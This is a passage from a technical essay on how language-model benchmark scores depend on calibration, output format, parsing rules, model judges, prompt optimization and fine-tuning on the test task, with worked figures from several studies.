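Calibration also changes comparisons between models. On SST-2 with four solved examples, it raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 59.1 to 79.9 per cent and that of the 175-billion-parameter version from 93.6 to 94.3, narrowing the gap between them from 34.5 points to 14.4. On AG News, the larger model's accuracy rose from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent. Its standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3, because much of the earlier variation had come from bias towards certain labels.

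Accuracy after calibration depends on the choice of empty input. For AG News without examples, accuracy was 48.5 per cent before calibration, 59.0 with the word "the" as the input, and 66.5 with an average over three inputs. "N/A" is also not neutral in every task. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model must decide whether one text follows from another. When both texts are "N/A", they match, and the model is biased towards "yes".

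Batch calibration instead estimates the bias from the average prediction over many real items, so it treats a label that really is common as a bias. This explains why it lost its advantage in the test by Seleznyov and colleagues when 90 per cent of the items shared a label. Neither correction helps with probability that the model assigns to words outside the label set, such as "Sure".

### Parseability and the Format Sensitivity Index

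The scoring program for the exam *MMLU-Pro* (2024) first searches the reply for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. A reply such as "I'd go with B" matches neither pattern. On hand-labelled replies to survey questions, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that string matching identified the model's choice only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a classifier trained on 1,000 such replies. Failures are rarer when models follow the requested format. In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rules worked for about 98 per cent of outputs from most models.

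If an unusable reply counts as wrong, accuracy is a product of two shares:

A = P × C

Here *P* is parseability and *C* is the share of usable replies that are correct. A wrapper can lower *A* by lowering either *P* or *C*, and *A* alone isn't enough to tell which one changed.

*Format Sensitivity Index*, by Deep Mehta of Adobe, measures both accuracy and parseability. Mehta ran four models on seven tasks with five wrappers, using 200 items per task and five runs per item, for a total of 140,000 replies. Six tasks were yes-or-no or multiple-choice tests, and the seventh was school maths with numerical answers. One wrapper asked for the answer alone, one for a JSON object, one for labelled fields, one for labelled fields between delimiters, and one for reasoning followed by an answer. The index is the spread of accuracy over the five wrappers, and a second index does the same for parseability.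 In this table, 1 stands for 100 percentage points:

| Mean over seven tasks | Spread of accuracy | 95 per cent interval | Spread of parseability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.607 to 0.872 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.418 to 0.655 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.088 to 0.379 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's spread is about 32 times Qwen's. Prompt length is unlikely to be the cause, because Mehta padded the wrappers with spaces to make their lengths similar. Keeping only the groups of prompts whose token counts differed by at most 5 per cent changed the mean spread from 0.391 to 0.394.

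The most extreme case is Phi-4 with the JSON wrapper, where 2.8 per cent of replies were usable and 0.7 per cent were correct, so accuracy among the usable replies was 0.7 / 2.8 = 25 per cent. The wrapper prohibited Markdown, but 85.3 per cent of replies began with a code fence, the row of backquotes that opens a block of code in Markdown. At least 11.9 per cent of all replies failed for another reason, since 14.7 per cent had no fence and at most 2.8 per cent were usable.

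The figure of 25 per cent is weak evidence of Phi-4's knowledge, because it comes from about 200 of 7,000 replies, in which the model departed from its normal format. Accuracy across all 7,000 replies could be anywhere from 0.7 per cent, if none of the unusable replies contained the right answer, to 97.9 per cent, if all of them did. Phi-4 scored above 75 per cent with the delimited fields, which is much better evidence of what it can do.

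Across all 140 combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.825. In a regression that controlled for model, task and wrapper, accuracy rose by 0.82 points for each additional point of parseability. Mehta treats this as support for the view that unreadable replies cause much of the variation in accuracy, but the scoring rule makes a strong relationship almost inevitable. Accuracy equals parseability multiplied by the share of usable replies that are correct, so one would expect a slope of about 0.8 if that share were about 80 per cent.

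The limit on reply length is a more serious problem. Mehta stopped every reply after 24 tokens, fewer than 20 words, so a model that properly followed the wrapper asking for reasoning before the answer would often run out of tokens before it reached the label. Since the spread depends only on the best and worst wrappers, one such failure can determine it. Qwen's parseability hardly varied, so Qwen either kept its reasoning very short or the program found a label in the unfinished text. A longer limit could have produced a different spread for every model, and the study can't show whether reasoning helps.

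### Constrained output

An evaluator can prevent unusable replies by restricting what the model can write. In grammar-constrained decoding, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero and picks the next token from the rest. If each label is a single token and the program always picks the most probable permitted one, the result is the same as with label-probability scoring. The weakness is also the same, because if the model would otherwise have started its reply with a word like "Sure", the probabilities of the label tokens may not show which label it would have given.

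Asking for a format and enforcing it have separate effects. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares free replies, replies after a request for JSON, and replies under an enforced JSON grammar. The effect of the request on three models ranged from a gain of 5.7 points in accuracy to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing the grammar then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Using the same grammar for all three would therefore shift the gap between Qwen and Llama by about 24 points in Qwen's favor.

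Such a loss can go unnoticed when every reply parses. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points of accuracy under an enforced XML grammar and 28 under a LaTeX one, but stayed close to its normal accuracy with JSON. Under the non-JSON grammars, replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and the answer field could contain a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The format was still valid, so only *C* fell. The paper suggests that this happened because the model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

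Enforcing the output format can also greatly improve a model's score. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), which tests models on writing data records such as orders and invoices, one weak model's score rose from 0 to 75 per cent with enforcement. But the score of the much larger Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent.

It is safer to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) tests this with six Qwen models on a puzzle about the last letters of words. Constraining the final answer raised accuracy for all six, by 1.1 to 2.7 points when the answer was in JSON and by 2.8 to 5.8 points when it was in plain text. For several models the gain is smaller than the stated margin of error, but the constrained and unconstrained answers followed the same reasoning text, so the consistent improvement is meaningful.

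### Model judges and apparent prompt sensitivity

A model judge receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches. It can accept wording that a fixed pattern would miss, but it can also be too generous. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that models used to extract answers sometimes supply one where the reply gave none. A judge's decisions also depend on its own prompt, and a program still has to read its verdict. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 judge set-ups in the evaluation toolkit OpenCompass quote a lettered question and then take the judge's first A or B as the verdict, even though that letter might be the judge's own answer to the question.

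Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, used a judge to test how much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored the four open models by label probability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the written replies of all seven. For each pair of templates, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

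ρ = 1 − 6 × Σₖ dₖ² / (K × (K² − 1))

where *K* is the number of models and *dₖ* is the difference between model *k*'s ranks under the two templates. They then averaged ρ over all pairs:

| Average rank correlation | Label probabilities, 4 models | Judge, same 4 models | Judge, all 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

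The first two columns are the fair comparison. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation partly because they are much stronger than the rest and rank highest under every template.

On ARC-Challenge, the remaining disagreement probably comes from a near tie between two models. When scored by the judge, the four open models averaged 82.6, 83.5, 85.9 and 90.3 per cent, with standard deviations of about 1 point or less, so only the first two are likely to swap ranks often. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives ρ = 0.8. If these two swapped under three of the twelve templates, the average correlation between templates would be 0.918, almost exactly the reported value.

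When Gemma-2-9B's answers on ARC-Challenge were read from label probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues write that the accuracies under the judge had a range of 0.17, or 17 points, but this is impossible with so small a standard deviation, because twelve values with a range of *R* have a standard deviation of at least *R* / √24, which here is 3.5 points. Their table gives standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.48 points with two judges, so the range in the text is probably a misprint, perhaps for 0.017.

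The comparison puts label-probability scoring at a disadvantage because five of the twelve templates require other words before the label, such as "The answer is" or "I have chosen option". A program that compares label probabilities at the start of the reply therefore checks the wrong position. Fixed rules can work well when they suit the task. On a set of maths problems, Hua and colleagues used rules that simplify formulas and recognise equivalent ones, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with both the rules and the judge.

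This also helps to explain why studies seem to disagree about which method is steadier. Sclar and colleagues and Seleznyov and colleagues found that accuracy varied less with label probabilities than with written replies. Hua and colleagues found the opposite, so neither method is steadier in general. The first two studies generally used prompts with solved examples, which show the model that a label comes next, and they read the written replies with simple rules. Hua and colleagues gave no examples on the multiple-choice tests and used a judge that tolerates different wording.

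The judge's decisions seem reliable on these tests. Three people checked 600 replies from each benchmark, and their majority verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the judge's on the multiple-choice questions (Cohen's κ of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). Switching to the judge also produced a small spread for an older model, Llama-2-7B, cutting the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raising average accuracy from 37.1 to 55.9 per cent.

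Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be mostly an artefact of evaluation. The results support this more strongly on ARC-Challenge than on the harder GPQA, where the same four models still had an average rank correlation of only 0.50 when the judge scored their answers. The human check also found more prompt sensitivity on GPQA. Gemma-2-9B was right with all twelve templates or wrong with all twelve on 52 per cent of the 50 GPQA questions checked, compared with 86 per cent on ARC-Challenge.

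These are small numbers from a single model, and the four open models may have had similar scores on GPQA, which would make their ranking unstable. But the human verdicts rule out scoring as the cause of the changed answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that changing the date mainly altered uncertain answers, which are more common on hard questions. A better scoring method removes the variation caused by scoring errors but leaves the variation in the model's own answers, which may be small on an easy test and considerable on a hard one.

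### Whether an unusable reply is an error

Evaluators count an unusable reply as wrong, leave it out, or replace it with a random label. In an invented example with four options per question, model A gives usable replies to 98 per cent of questions and is right on 80 per cent of those. Model B gives usable replies to 84 per cent and is right on 88 per cent of them.

| Score, per cent | Model A | Model B |
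|---|---|---|
| Unusable replies count as wrong | 78.4 | 73.9 |
| A random label replaces them | 78.9 | 77.9 |
| The evaluator leaves them out | 80.0 | 88.0 |

The models' replies are the same in every row, but the last rule reverses the ranking.

One argument against counting unusable replies as errors is that a knowledge test should measure knowledge. A code fence around the right answer doesn't show a lack of knowledge, and the evaluator chose the extraction rule and length limit that made the reply unusable. A strict rule also favours models whose usual output format happens to fit it. Hua and colleagues take this view, arguing that rigid matching marks correct answers as wrong.

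However, leaving out replies without a readable label can bias the comparison. If model B's replies tend to lack one on hard questions, its 88 per cent comes from an easier set of questions than model A's 80 per cent. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge does better to recover the missing labels by starting the reply for the model, allowing more tokens or using a judge. Some replies will still have no label, such as refusals, which don't show whether the model knew the answer.

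The opposite case is strongest when a program uses the label. If software that sorts customer messages by category can't parse the reply, the message goes unsorted, even if the model classified it correctly. Mehta makes this point about systems that depend on a strict format. For users of such systems, A is the right measure and C alone would be misleading.

A benchmark's parseability predicts parsing failures in a product only if both systems handle replies in the same way. The product's developer may strip code fences, repeat a failed request or enforce a grammar, any of which would change parseability. The relevant test therefore uses the product's own parser and settings and counts the failures that remain.

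Random replacement is the hardest rule to defend for either purpose. *MMLU-Pro* and *ABCD* both use it when extraction fails. It gives every item a label, as label-probability scoring does, and it puts a model with unreadable replies at chance level instead of zero. But the added points, (1 − P) / k on average for *k* options, reflect neither knowledge nor usefulness. With ten options, a model gains about one percentage point for every 10 per cent of its replies that are unreadable.

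## Tuning prompts and models for accuracy and instruction-following

Even with a sound scoring rule, an evaluator has to choose which prompt's score to report. Most evaluators use a single prompt for every model. But companies that build a product on a model rewrite the prompt until it works well, and model developers train their models on the kinds of questions that tests contain. Both practices raise scores, but more for some models than for others.

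### Shared, best and average accuracy

An evaluator who has tested model *m* on task *t* with *K* wrappers can report three figures:

- Shared-prompt accuracy is A(m, t, w₀), where every model receives the same wrapper *w₀*.
- Best-prompt accuracy is max_w A(m, t, w), so each model may have a different wrapper.
- Average accuracy is (1/K) × Σ_w A(m, t, w), the mean over a set of plausible wrappers.

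Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. One method is the standard prompt of HELM, and three of the others have the model reason step by step before it answers. On the ten-option exam MMLU-Pro, two of the models compare like this:

| MMLU-Pro accuracy, per cent | Shared (HELM prompt) | Best of five | Average of five |
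|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 | 68.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 68.6 | 58.0 |

Llama, which has about 18 times as many parameters, leads by 20 points under the shared prompt and by 6 on average, but the two models tie with the best prompts.

Testing models with a shared prompt shows how they compare on identical input. The test needs few resources, is easy to repeat, and suits someone who wants to replace one model with another without rewriting anything. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) call this kind of test model-centric and accept it for that purpose, but they object to using it to choose a model for an application. A company will tune its prompt before launch, so it needs to know how well each model does after tuning, and the model that scores highest with an untuned prompt may no longer do so then.

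Average accuracy is closer to what people can expect if they write a reasonable prompt and never test it against others. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) argues that benchmarks should report the distribution of scores over plausible prompts, or at least how much those scores vary, because the score from a single prompt can lie anywhere in that distribution. But the average depends on which prompts the evaluator counts as plausible. Without the three reasoning prompts, Qwen's average in the table would be 43.3 per cent.

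Mizrahi and colleagues had already proposed choosing how to summarize a model's accuracy across prompts based on the purpose of the evaluation. Anyone who wants to know a model's accuracy with its best prompt can now use a program to search for that prompt.

### How prompt optimization works

A prompt optimizer is a program that changes the instruction, the solved examples or both and leaves the model's weights alone. A typical run has five steps:

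1. The evaluator writes a starting prompt and divides the labelled items into training, validation and test sets.
2. The program runs the model on a few training items. A second language model, the critic, reads the mistakes and proposes a new instruction.
3. The program scores the new instruction on the validation items.
4. It keeps the new instruction if it beats the old one and discards it otherwise.
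5. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 2 to 4, the evaluator scores the surviving prompt on the test items.

Sadjoli and colleagues ran the TextGrad optimizer for up to eight rounds, with three proposals per round. Each proposal was based on five training items and had to improve the score on 100 validation items. GPT-4o was the critic for all models.

Other optimizers also choose the examples. MIPROv2 runs the model on training items, keeps those the model answers correctly as candidate examples, and has a language model write several instructions. It then tries combinations of instructions and examples, using earlier scores to choose the next combination. SIMBA compares a model's successful and failed attempts and turns the differences into rules for the prompt.

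A small validation set makes step 4 unreliable. Aali and colleagues had 35 validation items for MMLU-Pro, so an accuracy of 65 per cent had a standard error of 8 points. The prompt that MIPROv2 picked for Llama scored 56.5 per cent on the test items, 8 points below the untuned prompt.

### Rankings before and after tuning

Sadjoli and colleagues tested five models released in 2024, whose names they withhold, on three public datasets and five from their employer, the software company SAP. They ranked the models before and after tuning the instruction and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

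| Dataset | Task | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Assistant Routing | Sort requests into three types | 0.95 |
| Copilot Help Docs | Answer questions from product documentation | 0.53 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam | 0.40 |
| EDDE | Extract data from delivery notes | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 0.11 |
| Text-to-SQL | Write database queries | 0.00 |
| OpenbookQA | Multiple-choice science | −0.11 |
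| Copilot Consultancy | Advise customers on products | −0.40 |

The mean is 0.23. Five models form ten pairs, so a τ of 0.40 means that seven pairs kept their order and three reversed. No pair reversed on request routing, the only plain text-classification task. Its τ of 0.949 equals 9/√90, the result when nine pairs keep their order and the tenth is tied in one of the two rankings.

Tuning hardly changed accuracy on the routing task. Sadjoli and colleagues suggest that tuning adds little when models already do a task well, but they say the same of OpenbookQA, where the ranking changed almost completely. When models have nearly equal scores, small changes in accuracy can reorder them and produce a low τ. τ is also coarse with only five models, and two unrelated rankings would often give a value between −0.4 and 0.4. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization once, so some of the reordering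 may be due to chance in the optimization.

The highest score rose on every dataset, by 6.9 per cent on Copilot Help Docs, although some models scored lower. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place, ahead of three commercial models and an open model with 123 billion parameters. This surprising result may reflect the format of the answers more than mathematical ability, but that is hard to check while the models are anonymous.

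Aali and colleagues found that the best of the five methods raised a model's accuracy by 6 points on average, and that the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The two optimizers themselves contributed almost nothing to this. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5 per cent with HELM's prompt, 61.4 with the same instruction in a different layout, 66.2 with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3 with the optimizers.

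The request for reasoning also explains much of the change in the rankings. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with HELM's prompt and trailed it by 0.6 when each had its best prompt. o3 Mini is a reasoning model and works through a problem whatever the prompt, so it had little to gain from being asked to reason. On GPQA, however, tuning widened the gap between the same two models from 0.6 points to 4.3.

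Medec, in which models look for errors in clinical notes, is the benchmark in this study that most resembles text classification:

| Medec accuracy, per cent | HELM prompt | Best of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 68.7 | 69.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.8 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 60.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 59.8 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 62.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.1 | 56.6 | 4.5 |

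Aali and colleagues describe the gains on Medec as small and suspect that the models lack the necessary medical knowledge. This fits the four commercial models, but Llama gained 9 points and rose from fifth place to third. Its lead over Gemini is well within the margin of error, which is about 4 points.

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most of them newer, with six optimizers. Each model received a chess position and a list of the legal moves and had to pick the right one, much like a multiple-choice exam with many options. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. The study used 559 puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing. Each combination of model and optimizer was run three times, always starting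 from the same one-sentence instruction.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3 per cent of the test puzzles before tuning, behind GPT-5.6 Luna (31.7) and Muse Spark 1.2 (31.9). The SIMBA optimizer raised its accuracy to 33.9 per cent, ahead of both. No optimizer improved Luna's average, and one that adds solved examples lowered it by 8.5 points. Muse Spark's best result was 32.7 per cent, which was not a significant gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini didn't gain significantly either, so tuning clearly helped only four of the eight models.

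The significance tests compare repeated runs on the same puzzles, so they account for luck in the search but not for the choice of puzzles. They also don't correct for making 47 comparisons. Flash Lite's gain of 7.6 points is probably too large for either problem to explain. Qwen3.8 27B's gain of 2 points, about 11 puzzles, is less certain.

Tuned prompts, like the templates that Voronov and colleagues compared, did not transfer reliably between models. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. But a prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a system that can only choose among the legal moves, raised the average accuracy of all seven, so some tuned prompts contain generally useful advice.

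### Choosing the best prompt on the test items

An optimizer's final score should come from fresh items because the highest of several measured scores is usually too high. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 200 test items, and every one of them has a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.0283

or 2.83 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best prompt will therefore score about 80 + 1.54 × 2.83 = 84.4 per cent, although it is no better than the others. On 200 new items it would average 80 per cent again. Trying two prompts would inflate the score by 1.6 points, and trying a hundred would inflate it by 7.1.

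This calculation assumes that the prompts' errors are independent. In practice the prompts are tested on the same items, and most of them tend to get the hard items wrong. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At 80 per cent accuracy with independent errors, one prompt would be right and the other wrong on 32 per cent of the items. If that happens on only 8 per cent, ρ is 0.75, and the inflation for ten prompts falls by half, to 2.2 points.

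Comparing two models by their best scores can be unfair even when both are given ten prompts. A model whose answers change more from prompt to prompt has a lower ρ, so luck raises its best score more.

Aali and colleagues kept the test items away from the optimizers, as the procedure requires, but their best-prompt accuracy is the highest of five scores on those items, so it is still somewhat inflated. With 1,000 items and a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be less than a point, which is too little to explain an average gain of 6 points but enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. The gain also can't be negative, because HELM's prompt is one of the five, and Claude's gain of 0.0 on Medec means that the other four methods all did worse.

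### Unequal tuning effort

If a developer tunes the prompt for one model and leaves the others with a default, the comparison favours the tuned model even when the developer selects the prompt properly. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen studied a leaderboard from the MTEB project where this can happen because contributors may set their own prompts for their models. The leaderboard ranks embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers that a simple classifier can use to classify the text.

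The researchers tested six models on eleven tasks, including sentiment in tweets and film reviews, with about 40 short prompts per task. When bge-large used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any of the six could come first when the others used their worst prompts, even bge-small, which is last by default. A company writing its own comparison controls the other models' prompts, unlike a contributor to a public leaderboard.

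Most models' published scores were higher than their median scores across the 40 prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call selectively reporting a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. They add that developers can do this without intending to mislead, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

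Another, more innocent explanation is that a contributor's prompt may resemble the ones in the model's training more closely than the 40 test prompts do. Some defaults were also poor choices, since the BGE models' published scores on two of the three classification tasks were far below those from most of the 40 prompts. All six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may vary less.

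Equal tuning effort is hard to define. Lesort and colleagues ran each optimizer with its recommended settings, which use different amounts of computation. An evaluator could instead give each model the same number of calls or the same budget, but the two differ greatly. Under the untuned prompt, a call to GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 11 times as much as a call to Flash Lite, so the same budget would buy Flash Lite about 11 times as many calls. The starting prompt may also suit some models better than others, as may instructions written by a critic such as GPT-4o. An evaluator can at least disclose how many prompts each model received and on which items.

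### Selecting for accuracy and obedience at once

A better prompt can raise accuracy by improving the model's choices or by making more of its replies usable. In Sadjoli and colleagues' delivery-note task, one model returned empty values until it was given the tuned prompt, and they present this change as an improvement in instruction-following. Aali and colleagues measured instruction-following directly with IFEval, which uses requirements that a program can check. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4 per cent with a plain prompt and 78.8 per cent with one tuned by MIPROv2.

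Most optimizers work from a single score. In the chess study, a reply in invalid JSON counted as wrong, and before tuning, 9.0 per cent of Muse Spark's moves and 4.9 per cent of Flash Lite's were illegal or unreadable. An optimizer could therefore have raised the score by fixing only the format.

Selecting on accuracy alone can also discard the prompt that produces the best judgements. An invented example has two prompts for the same model:

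| Per cent | Parseability | Correct among usable replies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 99 | 80 | 79.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 85 | 90 | 76.5 |

The optimizer keeps prompt 1. If the finished product can repair malformed replies, and those replies are right as often as the others, prompt 2 would reach 90 per cent accuracy and prompt 1 only 80, so choosing prompt 1 lowers accuracy by 10 points. A fixed requirement, such as at least 98 per cent parseability, can also lower accuracy, because it may exclude the most accurate prompt.

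Choosing prompts that make a model follow the required format also hides differences between models. If the evaluator drops every prompt that led a model to break the format, all the models in the final comparison seem to follow instructions well, including one that followed the format for only one prompt in ten. A user who writes a new prompt for that model will probably see the failures again. Reporting the share of replies that can be parsed and the accuracy of those replies, both before and after tuning, would reveal the problem.

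### A model trained on its own prompt

Developers can also tune a model to a prompt. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) describe a system from PayPal that reads documents about a planned product or policy change and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. They tested it on 50 real cases, ten for each action, and used what happened in each case as the correct label. They fine-tuned one of their models, Qwen3-32B, on examples that a larger model had produced.

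On 11 of these cases, the fine-tuned model scored 0 per cent with a generic prompt and 73 per cent (8 of 11) with the finished system's prompt. The weights, cases and scoring program were the same both times. Fine-tuning had tied the model's output format to the system's prompt, so it ranked last of three models with the generic prompt and first with the system's prompt. The sample is small, but the 95 per cent intervals, roughly 0 to 26 per cent and 43 to 90 per cent, do not overlap.

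The zero score is mainly a formatting failure. With the generic prompt, the models wrote actions such as "delay_release" and "rollback", which are not in the label set. A human reader would accept "delay_release" as "delay", so a more tolerant scoring rule might have given the models some credit. Khedar and colleagues treat this prompt as a test of whether models keep to the label set, not of their judgement.

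A second experiment used all 50 cases and added a block of text to the system's prompt that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging:

| Accuracy on 50 cases, per cent | System's prompt | With definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38 | 66 |

The fine-tuned model was significantly better than all three commercial models when the prompt left out the label definitions, but did not differ significantly from any of them when the definitions were included. All four models received the same prompt in each test, but the fine-tuned model had been trained on the prompt without definitions, while the commercial models had to infer what the labels meant. The correct label was "mitigate" in 10 of the 50 cases. The commercial models chose it in 33 to 36 cases without the definitions and in 16 to 19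 with them.

With only 50 cases, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the models are equally good. Khedar and colleagues disclose that Claude Opus 4.8 helped label the cases. The added text addresses an error that the models made on these same cases. If the researchers wrote it after seeing those results, they were tuning on the test items, although gains of 24 to 34 points are too large for this to be the whole explanation.

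### Training on the test task

The same thing can happen on a larger scale when developers prepare a model for the style of well-known benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from cheating, where a model has an unfair advantage because it has seen the test questions. A model that has practised multiple-choice questions in general has only trained on the task, which the paper considers acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

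To measure its effect, they tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, *c* is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above the chance level *r*, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

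To correct for this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same amount of data before testing them, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and, for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ was no longer significantly different from zero. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, with a maximum of 21.

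Changing the prompt format also made the newer models' advantage appear or disappear. Two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, traditionally use the older multiple-choice layout, which leaves the options out of the prompt, and newer models had no significant advantage in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions with lettered options, a large advantage appeared. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the advantage there vanished. Training had therefore produced a model-by-prompt interaction. The newer models were better at answering lettered questions, but these tests don't show that they knew more.

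The correction also worked in a controlled test. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which recreated a gap like the one between the older and newer models. They then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, which closed the recreated gap.

The practice questions have to match the test quite closely. The same fine-tuning closed only 19 per cent of the gap on MMLU-Pro and 33 per cent on a set of hard maths problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. With MMLU-Pro cut to four options, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

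The case for the correction is weaker for GSM8K than for MMLU, because training on 600,000 solved maths problems teaches a model mathematics as well as a format. If the newer models had already learned real skills from similar material, the correction would remove their advantage by teaching every model those skills. A user who won't fine-tune the model would still benefit from the skills it already has.

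Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, address this objection by separating a model's performance as released from its potential after adaptation. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, including SST-2 and eight other language-understanding tasks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning, the ranking on one benchmark was a better guide to the rankings on the others. The average τ between the rankings on two benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and from 0.54 to 0.75 within the nine language-understanding tasks.

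These figures may make the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and they needed at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, which many newer benchmarks don't have.

The choice of training examples can itself be a confound. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on 500 maths problems differed by more than 16 points depending on the source. As an alternative, they first train the model by reinforcement learning on only one labelled question, which teaches it the format. They then have it answer each benchmark question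 repeatedly, without the correct answers, and reward the replies that match its most common answer.

The choice of the labelled question changed accuracy by less than a point. Training on the test questions could make a model fit those questions too closely, so Wang and Heckel also trained on half of them and tested on the other half, where accuracy was almost the same.

### Instruction tuning and the gaps between models

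Wang and Heckel also compared a base model for mathematics with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published scores, but most of this lead disappeared when Wang and Heckel gave every model the same preparation. The published scores came from different papers, so differences in prompts and scoring may account for part of the gap. One version, trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead, so some fine-tuning does more than teach a format.

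Fine-tuning only some models therefore widens the measured differences. Fine-tuning all of them in the same way usually narrows the differences, but not always. Khedar and colleagues applied one procedure and one set of examples to five models:

| Accuracy on 50 cases, per cent | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36 | 50 |
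| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 60 |

After fine-tuning, the gap between the best and worst of the four larger models fell from 40 points to 12. Across all five models, the gap grew from 40 points to 56, because the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, gave unusable replies in 35 of the 50 cases. Only the changes for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B were statistically significant.

Instruction tuning can also give two versions of the same model very different ranks. On a question-answering test that Zhang and colleagues used, the base version of Gemma-2-9B ranked 1st of 61 models and the instruction-tuned version 17th. The two versions of Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and 24th. After identical fine-tuning for the test, the Gemma models ranked 1st and 2nd and the Qwen models 3rd and 4th. Since a little fine-tuning brought their ranks close to those of the base versions, the instruction-tuned versions had evidently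 not lost the knowledge that the test required.

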